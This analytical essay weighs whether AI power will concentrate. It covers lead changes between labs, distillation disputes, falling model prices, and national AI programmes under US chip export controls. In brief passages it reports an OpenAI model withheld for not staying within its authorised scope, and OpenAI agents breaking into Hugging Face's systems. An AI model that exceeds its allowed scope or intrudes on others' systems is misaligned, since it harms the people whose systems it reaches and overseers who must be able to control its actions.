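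Those are changes in the leading model, and the leading company doesn't always change too. Among the record holders that Epoch AI lists from September 2024, OpenAI replaced its own o1-mini with o1 and its own o3 with o3-pro. A company that kept replacing its own best model could lead for years even if each model led for an average of only seven weeks. But several companies have shared the lead. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 broke a three-way tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the Intelligence Index, and in November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon there, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported.

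This is the best evidence for the optimists' first premise. Three companies with their own researchers and data keep overtaking each other without relying on each other's weights. But all three are American, and in Epoch's data every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. If the US government took charge of its AI companies, the important lag would be between the United States and the countries following it, which is months rather than weeks.

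### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. In April White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract capabilities from American models, mostly by entities in China. AI Central notes that the memo came out the day before DeepSeek released its V4 model. DeepSeek's technical report put V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier.

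Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Outside observers mostly agree with Anthropic that distillation occurred, though not necessarily on how much it mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, mentions in passing, as if undisputed, that GLM-5.2 "is distilled from Claude". Cloutier and colleagues treat distillation as one of several reasons nothing stays secret for long.

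Both sides could be partly right. A developer can train on another model's answers and still do a lot of original research. Public scores don't show how much each contributed, but a follower's weak spots might offer a clue. In a joint British and American test of how well models could exploit real flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, and Kimi K3 trailed them by a wide margin. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation. Closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers might learn little about it. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on cyber skills, or had fewer chips to train with.

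Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. If distillation has been the main way Chinese developers catch up, lags should lengthen for the models they train from late 2026 onwards. If lags stay at three or four months, the Chinese labs' account will look much more plausible. This is only a rough test, because the United States tightened access to chips at about the same time.

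How followers catch up matters for the number of controllers. A follower that does its own research can continue whatever the leader does, and may eventually overtake it. A follower that relies on distillation can't start copying until the leader offers a model, and the leader can make copying harder or stop selling access. If followers rely on distillation, the lag is short partly because the leader chooses to keep selling access.

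### What the leaders keep back

Every lag in the table starts from a model that outsiders could test. What matters for power is when each developer first had the capability, which adds a correction:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If a leader uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own after one month, a measured lag of 64 days means a true lag of about four months. The true lag can also be shorter than the measured one, if the follower holds its model back for longer than the leader did. Z.ai, for instance, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of cyber risk. Raschka warns that labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models, but there is no public record of how much earlier.

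In 2026 the leading developers held back more of their best models. On 21 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". Ten days later, according to Jordamøn (2026) in *The AI Landscape*, OpenAI adopted the same approach for GPT-5.5-Cyber. It later also limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

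Governments can take a model off the market too. On 12 June the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. GLM-5.2 came out a day later, and Z.ai left Fable and Mythos out of its comparisons. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind by thezvi's estimate, which counts from public release and ignores the Mythos class of models. The gap is larger if those models are included.

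A withheld model isn't necessarily better at everything. Some of these were specialised for cyber work, and an unreliable model like GPT-6.1 Astra may be of limited use even to its owner. But the developer can still use a withheld model internally, and rivals can't distil it without access. When leaders stop releasing their best models, the measured lag may well shrink because followers are catching up with public models that have stopped improving, while the true lag could be growing.

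### Did the pauses help the followers?

OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of one kind until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Anthropic said in August that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

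A pause that applies only to the leader shortens the true lag by at most the length of the pause. Launch lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the timing of the pauses mostly doesn't fit that drop. The 64 days are counted from the release of Fable 5.1 at the start of September, a date OpenAI's later pause can't have changed. The summer pauses might have shortened the lag if they delayed closed models that would otherwise have reached the same score in August. A two-week pause at OpenAI would explain less than half of the drop, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether that company's pause delayed Fable 5.1 at all.

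Any effect of the September pause will show up later, once open-weight models reach scores that the leaders would have reached sooner without it. The effect may be small, because one company's pause didn't stop Google and Anthropic from moving the public frontier forward that autumn, and it makes little difference to a follower in China which American company is in front. Quintin Pope had argued in 2023 that a pause binding only some of the leaders would let the rest pull ahead.

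### What a close race is evidence for

Followers usually catch up with public models within two to seven months on published tests, and perhaps ten on private ones. David Sacks took the leapfrogging of 2025 as a sign that no developer would pull away. Beren Millidge objected that people who expect a single winner also predict a close race at this stage, and that objection also applies to the longer record of 2026.

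Some made-up numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose the chance of seeing a race this close in 2026 was 90 per cent if the world is heading for many controllers, and 75 per cent if it is heading for one. Somebody who began with even odds should now give many controllers

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 55 per cent.

The seventeen changes of leader are only weak evidence about whether AI will have one controller or many, because most of them would have happened under either outcome. They would be stronger evidence if a future single winner should already have been visibly ahead by 2026, but few people who expect a single winner claim that.

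The cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe is a little more informative. Reasoning models and agents were breakthroughs that each gave one developer a head start, and both times the others caught up faster than before. Anyone who expects the next breakthrough to end this cycle has to explain why it will be different. The usual explanation is that AI systems will be doing the research themselves, and nobody has yet measured a lag from a period when AI did most of the work.

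## Do falling prices and interchangeable models spread power?

Followers that catch up within months become rival sellers, and competition between sellers can weaken all of them. Suppose a developer spends $1 to run a model for a job and charges $3. A rival with an equally good model can take its customers by charging $2.90, the first developer can respond with $2.80, and both have reason to keep cutting until the price is just above $1. Most of the benefit then goes to users. Neither developer earns a monopolist's profit or gains much by threatening to cut a customer off, because the customer can switch to the other.

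This economic case for expecting commoditization to spread power depends on prices falling and on customers treating rival models as substitutes. Prices have fallen, but customers treat the models as substitutes only for some work.

### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling thirteenfold a year, based on the cheapest combination of model and settings that reached a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens models used by the lowest available price per token. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) It found that this cost fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest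 GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to an official price index. Zhu scored each model's capability using 64 benchmarks, then estimated how the price per token of a given capability changed across all the models on sale, not just the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. At that rate, AI becomes 4.6 times cheaper in three years, compared with about 2,200 times at Epoch's rate.

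These studies disagree partly because they cover different periods and measure different things. But even the lowest prices for models above a fixed capability fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year in Zhu's data. We can safely say that a given capability gets cheaper, but how quickly is much less certain.

Buyers care about the price of a finished job, which can change differently from the price per token. If a model's price per token halves but it uses four times as many tokens, the price of the job doubles. Zhu reported a result on price per completed task in the first version of his paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. The token counts came from a single measurement that summer, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month. One version of the per-task index is compatible with anything from a fall of 46 per cent a year to a more than fourfold rise. Gundlach and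 colleagues counted tokens for each model, so their study is better evidence that finished work has become cheaper, at least for answering benchmark questions.

The best available performance has meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on one set of puzzles. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that bills are rising because models are doing longer tasks, not because they are worse value. It estimates that frontier models cost about three per cent as much as a person on the longest tasks they can complete half the time, and that this share has not increased. Last year's capability still gets cheaper for everyone, but making full use of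 this year's takes a bigger budget.

### A monopolist would cut prices too

In Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, falling prices appear as a sign of a more competitive market. They may be, but a monopolist whose costs fall also cuts its price, because it can earn more by selling more. In the simplest textbook model, the monopolist charges

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

where e is the percentage by which sales rise when the price drops by one per cent. If e is 2, the price is twice the cost. When the cost of running the model falls from $1 to 10 cents, the monopolist lowers its price from $2 to 20 cents. Users get a tenfold price cut and the monopolist keeps the same percentage margin.

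Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from competition as causes of falling prices. They assumed that the price of an open-weight model stays close to the cost of running it, because anyone with the hardware can sell access to it. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster than prices of open ones, which suggests that competition was reducing the closed developers' margins. But better algorithms contributed the most, about threefold a year, so a good part of the price fall could have happened with a single seller.

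In Zhu's data, developers also seem to compete mainly by offering more for the same money, rather than by cutting prices. The prices of models already on sale fell by only about seven per cent a year, and the average price of the models on offer rose slightly. Capability got cheaper because developers kept releasing better models at prices close to those of the old ones. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. This kind of competition benefits users too, but it rewards the developers who can build the next model.

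### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of models. According to Banyan Hill, a publisher of investment newsletters, Vercel's data show that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from seven per cent at the end of 2025 to over 71 per cent in September 2026. They accounted for only about 23 per cent of estimated spending in September. Vercel published the June and July figures in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures are from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

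| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price ÷ average open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 |
| September | 71% | 23% | about 8 |

The last column follows from the other two. In September, for example, it is

(77/29) / (23/71) ≈ 8.

Customers moved most of their tokens to open-weight models within a few months, yet kept paying about eight times as much per token for the rest. They wouldn't do that if they considered the models interchangeable. Vercel thinks buyers decide what quality a task needs, then look for the best price among models of that quality. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of customers' coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of their coding spending.

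However, the boundary between the cheap and expensive tiers moves. Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the dating app Tinder's annualised AI spending rose from $1 million in January to $10 million in July. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said frontier models were already intelligent enough for 90 per cent of the app's tasks, and that he might stop needing them if open-weight models caught up. The telephone company AT&T ran about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and wanted to reach 70 per cent within a year.

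Rivals could win share even in the expensive tier. Anthropic took at least 61 per cent of spending on the gateway every month from December 2025 to August 2026. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that this share had halved to about 32 per cent by Vercel's November report. OpenAI's share was near 15 per cent, up from nine in December but no higher than in June, so it was not simply replacing Anthropic as the dominant seller. Among teams that dropped a model, six in ten moved to a different developer. This is better evidence of substitution than the token counts because it concerns the customers who were paying the most.

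Vercel's customers aren't typical, though. Clubic points out that the gateway exists to make switching easy, and Vercel describes changing models as a one-line edit. A bank that has spent a year connecting one company's model to its records will find switching harder. The gateway's data also omit customers who buy directly from a developer and companies that run open models on their own machines. Its spending figures use the published price for every token, so they don't reflect discounts.

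Falling prices have not stopped the leading developers from growing. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at more than $65 billion a year, an unaudited figure that extends a recent pace over twelve months. Revenue can grow while prices fall if usage rises fast enough. In OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, Peter Walker of the model marketplace OpenRouter writes that the average price paid there fell from 77 to 14 cents per million tokens between January 2025 and late September 2026. Over the same period, weekly use rose from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion. Multiplying price by volume shows that weekly spending rose about sixtyfold, from about $0.4 million to $23 million.

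Anthropic's high revenue doesn't mean it has a monopolist's margins. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. But a company with thin margins can still gain influence from its size and reinvest its revenue in hardware.

### Would one seller be cheaper than several?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second set under the same street would be a waste. The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly. Because a developer pays for training only once, the average cost per unit of work is

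average cost = F/Q + c

where F is the cost of training, Q the amount of work sold and c the cost of running the model for one unit. The developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost and can undercut everyone else.

The strength of this effect depends on the size of the market. Suppose training a frontier model costs $10 billion and running it for everyone who wants it costs another $10 billion. One developer could serve the market for $20 billion, while three would need $40 billion in total, because each has to train its own model. If running costs grow to $100 billion, one developer needs $110 billion and three need $130 billion, only 18 per cent more. One seller is still cheaper, but customers may be willing to pay the difference to have a choice. But if training costs grow as fast as the market, the advantage of a single seller doesn't shrink.

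Models also go out of date much faster than water pipes. Vercel's November report put their half-life on its gateway at about six weeks, so a rival with a better model doesn't have to wait long for a chance to win customers. But the same turnover forces developers to pay F again and again, which is easiest for those with the most revenue, so the newcomers it lets in are those that are already rich.

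AI has not become a natural monopoly so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly traded the lead, and Walker counts 862 models that launched on OpenRouter between the start of 2024 and the autumn of 2026. The number of models handling more than a trillion tokens a week on the platform rose from three to 27 in six months. Open-weight models add another kind of competition because companies other than the developer can sell them. US-headquartered companies serve 44 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens on Chinese-built models. If DeepSeek raises its price for a model whose weights are public, another host can offer the same model for less.

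Developers still have to pay for training, and if competition drives the price all the way down to c, none of them recovers F. Cloutier and colleagues raise the possibility that cheap open models will commoditize AI models, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' margins. Dean Ball described developers earning back much of a model's cost in a window of a few months. If followers shorten that window by copying and undercutting the leaders, fewer companies may be willing to train at the frontier.

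Open-weight developers have an even harder time recovering their costs. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by the Japanese technology site @IT, Nvidia funds open models because it hopes to sell more chips, while Alibaba uses its own to attract cloud customers. Chinese developers also have state money behind them. These sponsors can change their minds. Meta, which used to publish its best models, kept the weights of Muse Spark to itself, and Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to K2. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3- and 4.6-fold, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the present level of cheap capability is fairly secure, but further increases depend on sponsors who get something other than a profit on the models.

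### Fifty times more for everyone

Suppose the sponsors stay and prices fall fiftyfold. At Epoch's rate this would take about a year and a half, and at Zhu's nearly eight years. A small buyer has $10 million to spend on AI and a big one has $10 billion. If a unit of AI work costs $1 at first and two cents later, they can buy:

| | At $1 per unit | At 2 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer with $10 million | 10 million units | 500 million units |
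| Buyer with $10 billion | 10 billion units | 500 billion units |
| Ratio | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Cheaper inference lets everyone buy more of it, but it doesn't narrow the relative gap between large and small buyers. If the price falls fiftyfold and budgets stay the same, both can buy fifty times more, and a buyer with a thousand times the budget still gets a thousand times as much.

The small buyer may still be much better off than before. If checking all its software for security flaws takes 300 million units, it can afford the check at the new price but couldn't at the old one, while the big buyer could afford it at either price. A lower price does reduce inequality when a fixed amount of work is enough, which is probably true of Tinder's everyday tasks. Military research and contests between hackers and defenders are different, because there is no obvious point at which more work stops helping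 and each side's result depends on what the other can do.

Falling prices also help people who want to control others. Quintin Pope imagined a government using AI to read everyone's messages. In a country of 50 million people who each send 100 messages a day, at 30 tokens a message, the government would process 150 billion tokens daily. This would have cost about $42 million a year at OpenRouter's average price in January 2025, and would cost less than $8 million at the September 2026 price. AT&T told the *Financial Times* that it already processes 45 billion tokens a day, so the volume is no great obstacle either. Citizens would also be able to afford more AI, but it isn't clear how that would stop the government from reading their messages.

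The thousandfold ratio assumes that both buyers pay the same price. A developer that uses its own model pays only the cost of running it, so if it charges outsiders twice that cost, it gets twice as much work from each dollar as they do. All buyers also need machines to run the models, and a few companies may own those machines.

### Capabilities that are not for sale

Prices are evidence only about models that people can buy. In 2026 the leading developers restricted some of their strongest models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's specialised cyber models, to selected users. Other users could not get these models at the listed price or, presumably, at a much higher one. The developers decided who received the capability, and competition is supposed to take that sort of leverage away from them.

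They had a serious reason for doing it, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals. But restrictions can leave defenders without help. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in July, the company turned to closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT's summary of RedMonk's analysis, Hugging Face instead used GLM, an open-weight model from China, for its defence. It mattered that this substitute existed and that nobody could switch it off.

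Governments can also restrict access, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5 in June. Vercel recorded rapid adoption in the few days before Anthropic suspended access. When the model came back on 1 July, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. Most of the early customers had apparently switched to something else. Being able to switch protected them from the loss of one model, but it would have protected them less if the government had also removed the alternatives. In late July the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, though Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban and decided against it.

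Restrictions of this kind lose their effect as other developers catch up. Given how far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks, if a developer withholds such a capability today, it and a few rivals might be the only ones to have it for about half a year. During that time, the price of other capabilities can keep falling without giving anyone else access to the withheld one.

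## Can national champions keep several countries in the contest?

Companies usually leave a market once they stop expecting a profit from it. If competition makes frontier models unprofitable, some governments may still pay for a domestic developer for other reasons. The case for many controllers would then depend on what governments get for their money rather than on whether anyone profits from models, and they are spending much of it on American chips.

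### Why governments pay

Governments have good reason to fear losing access to foreign models, as the American ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5 showed in June. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), points out that American companies could also decide on their own to cut a weaker state off from models or compute during a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

A domestic model is a kind of insurance against this. Suppose a government sees a 5 per cent chance each year of losing foreign models, and expects the loss to cost its economy $50 billion. A domestic model that could do all the same work would then be worth

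0.05 × $50 billion = $2.5 billion a year,

even if it never earned anything. A model that could do half the work would still be worth $1.25 billion. But a government can get much of this insurance almost for free by downloading a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. Fear of losing access explains why countries want models that run on their own machines. It doesn't fully explain why they would train them from scratch.

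Military need is a better reason, because few defence ministries want to depend on a rival's model. In Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*, David Ha, who heads the Japanese company Sakana AI, says Japan can't take access to American or Chinese models for granted in security work. Sakana signed a research agreement with Japan's defence ministry in July. Even the Pentagon has had trouble with a domestic supplier. Segal describes how it fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, then designated the company a supply chain risk while Anthropic's model was supporting operations in Iran. Another country's defence ministry would have much less leverage over Anthropic.

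Language is a weaker reason to train a model from scratch. Ha argues that foreign models reflect their developers' perspectives and handle Japanese social questions poorly. Yet Sakana built its Japanese model, Namazu, by adapting models from Meta and DeepSeek.

Ministers also care about prestige. When South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, announced the results of a national AI contest in August, he said they strengthened the country's position as one of the top three AI powers.

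### Ten Chinese developers, perhaps one controller

China is the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that NDTV cites.

How many controllers this adds depends on how far the Chinese state directs its companies. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, describes companies that spend far more effort competing with each other than coordinating against the United States. He says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. But he accepts that the state can direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. Segal goes further and sees "little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command". He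 thinks the United States has not yet settled whether companies or the state should govern AI. In a crisis, the Chinese state could therefore become the single controller of many developers' AI, while American developers might remain separate controllers.

### South Korea's moving target

South Korea's attempt to become a third AI power is the best documented. In June 2025 its government began a contest to build Korean models that perform about 95 per cent as well as the world's best. The government eliminates teams in rounds and lends chips to those that remain.

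The results were quite good for a programme that was 14 months old. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that all four models in the second round scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The ministry said that one of them, Motif 3, scored 47, which put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. (That isn't comparable with the 47 that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in November, after the index's tests had changed.)

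The government then eliminated Motif. Experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points, and Ryu said that Motif had done worse on usability. Dropping it may have been sensible for a government that wants Korean factories and offices to use AI. But Motif had the strongest known claim to compete abroad, so the model a government backs as its national champion may not be the country's strongest competitor.

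LG, one of the survivors, has since improved. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that LG's new model scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. LG ran these tests itself and chose which ones to publish, so the scores are weaker evidence than Motif's ranking.

By then the government had begun to doubt its target. Ryu said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* that the gap widened after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" he asked.

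The target was also vaguer than it sounded. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 95 per cent of the best closed model's score in April 2026, although it was more than six months behind. Performance could instead mean the length of the tasks a model can complete, which Mozilla found was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. On that measure, a follower with 95 per cent of the leader's performance is only

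5.5 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.4 months

behind, or about twelve days. South Korea could have hit or badly missed its target with the same model, depending on the scale.

The government now plans a separate frontier programme for 2027. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) puts the state's investment at 4.7 trillion won, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. The existing contest was supplying about 1,000 older Nvidia chips. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon cited cybersecurity threats as one reason for the new programme, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

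Ryu called this a higher goal, but the programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, not the American ones. In November the best Chinese open model scored 72 per cent as high as the leading model on the Intelligence Index. Private companies have to match the state's funding, which would bring the total to about $7 billion. Segal puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024 alone.

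The Korean companies told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources instead of spreading chips among rivals. South Korea may therefore have to reduce its number of developers to stay in the contest.

### Japan and the rest

Japan is spending more than South Korea but has produced less so far. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that the government has committed up to one trillion yen over five years to a model from a consortium led by the technology investor SoftBank, partly to reduce reliance on American and Chinese AI. Most of the money depends on progress. Hsiao (2026) describes in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* plans to use 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips to develop a Japanese model that handles more than text. Sakana was due to start work in November on its own model, Sawara,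 and hoped to release a small version in early 2027.

The Japanese government is also paying for chip research, though with American help. According to Periodista Digital's *PFN y Tenstorrent, elegidas para proyecto NEDO para desarrollar xPU* (2026), a state agency chose the Japanese company Preferred Networks and the American company Tenstorrent for a five-year project on AI processors. The project won't end Japanese developers' dependence on Nvidia any time soon.

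If Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China in August, then no model from France, India, Japan, Switzerland or the Gulf had matched it. That includes models from Mistral, a private French company that sells AI to businesses and publishes the weights of some of its models. Mistral has a commercial reason to exist, which many national projects lack, but it is in the second tier.

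| Country | Main efforts | Standing | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and others | About three months behind the frontier in December | Nvidia, often rented abroad, and increasingly Huawei |
| South Korea | Motif, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | Tenth-best model in the world in August | Nvidia |
| France | Mistral | Below Motif 3 in August | Nvidia |
| Japan | SoftBank's consortium, Noetra, Sakana | Below Motif 3 in August; Sawara due in 2027 | Nvidia |
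| India | Sarvam, a start-up with state support | Below Motif 3 in August | Nvidia |
| Switzerland | Apertus, from public universities | Below Motif 3 in August | Nvidia |
| Gulf states | Falcon, from a state institute in Abu Dhabi | Below Motif 3 in August | Mostly American |

The models below Motif 3 could be nearly as good or far behind, and they can still be useful. Apertus, for example, lets researchers inspect its training data, which is valuable even if the model is nowhere near the frontier.

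### Who decides where the chips go

The last column of the table shows that Washington has a say in almost everyone's plans. Since 2022, companies have needed a US licence to ship Nvidia's H100, once its leading AI chip, to China. Chinese developers responded by renting access to chips they couldn't buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

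The US then both tightened and loosened its export controls within a year. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), ended the presumption that the government would refuse export licences for certain chips. BIS would now consider each case, under conditions in the Federal Register that include capping shipments to China at half of what American customers receive. Graylin reported a few months later that Nvidia had apparently sold none of the newly permitted H200 chips there. Beijing, Graylin added, was making its own companies seek approval to buy them, so both governments were restricting Chinese developers, though for opposite reasons.

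In November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on buying chips by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s, and linked sites count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November, and operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

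Other countries that pay for AI to escape American control may also need American permission to get the hardware. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. It even affects countries that design their own chips, because factories need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved or authorised the designer. Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised", so without separate approval they face immediate disruption.

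The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to tell companies that export law didn't cover renting out computing capacity. The bureau also lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023.

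### What the rules have done to Chinese developers

Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in late November that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One of them said that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only about a week, so it can hardly have caused most of the delay. Z.ai released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

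Moonshot has more to lose from the rule because it rents most of its computing power abroad. One of Reuters' sources said the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, which might delay Kimi K4 until around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the licence requirement applies there too.

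These accounts are anonymous and their sources may have reasons to exaggerate, but they fit what outside analysts expect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI in general.) Chan says obstacles to distillation mostly slow the updates between flagship models, while losing rented chips slows the huge training runs that flagships need. He expects the gap to widen in the near term.

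The obvious way out is Chinese hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's Ascend chips and moving its software off Nvidia's platform. The switch is slow because developers have spent years tuning their code for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its next one should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running models. A developer would need 25 of them to match one Rubin's operations per second, but only about five to match its memory bandwidth, which often limits speed in practice.

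China could make up some of the difference by building more chips and supplying more electricity. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA also quotes, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the American rules will have made China more independent. Chan also expects China to become more independent in the long run, so his forecast of a wider gap doesn't imply that China will drop out.

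### Three forecasts

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, expects neither the United States nor China to win the AI race outright. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, which appears in QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". The two countries compete over frontier models, computing infrastructure, the spread of their technology abroad, and AI in robots, factories and weapons, and a lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. The United States could keep the best models and most of the world's compute, while China spreads cheaper models and puts AI into machines.

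Kahl thought that the American decision to sell H200s made this outcome even more likely, because "good enough" chips would help China spread its technology. That part of his argument now looks weak, given the apparent lack of sales and the November rule. But his forecast doesn't depend on it, because China already had strong manufacturing and popular open models without the H200.

Graylin thinks more countries can win. He argues that AI has no finish line, and that the contest is mostly about how widely countries use it. By his figures, developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 variants. He says Chinese open models are becoming the base for national AI projects across the developing world. He also cites reports that the American military planned operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model, because certifying a new one takes so long.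 If the world's strongest military uses AI that old, a country whose best model is a year behind may be at little disadvantage in practice.

This is a good argument about who will benefit from AI, but it is less convincing about who will have power over it. A ministry that runs its services on Qwen can keep doing so whatever Alibaba decides, but it can't make the next version. Graylin's estimate of a two-to-three-month gap between Chinese and American models also predates the autumn's obstacles to distillation and renting.

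Segal is the most sceptical about middle powers, by which he means the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. They hope to lead in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, and to gain as much from using AI as others gain from inventing it. He wonders if AI sovereignty, a nation's control over its own AI from chips to models, is more than a "pipe dream" for them. He thinks the middle powers will never catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous resources and AI begins to speed up its own development.

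South Korea's experience shows that a country can enter the contest quickly but may struggle to keep up. It went from very few developers to the tenth-best model in the world in little more than a year. In the same period, its officials concluded that the frontier was moving away from them, even though AI was not yet doing most of the research. If progress speeds up much further, a national programme that takes a year to get through parliament and buy its chips will start out far behind the frontier.

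### Two powers with dependants

The evidence from 2026 fits a contest between the United States and China, with other countries dependent on them, better than one among many national powers. National programmes have added capable developers, and South Korea's are close enough to Chinese developers in capability to take seriously. But no programme has shown that it can stay in the contest without American chips, and some projects that count as sovereign start from American or Chinese models.

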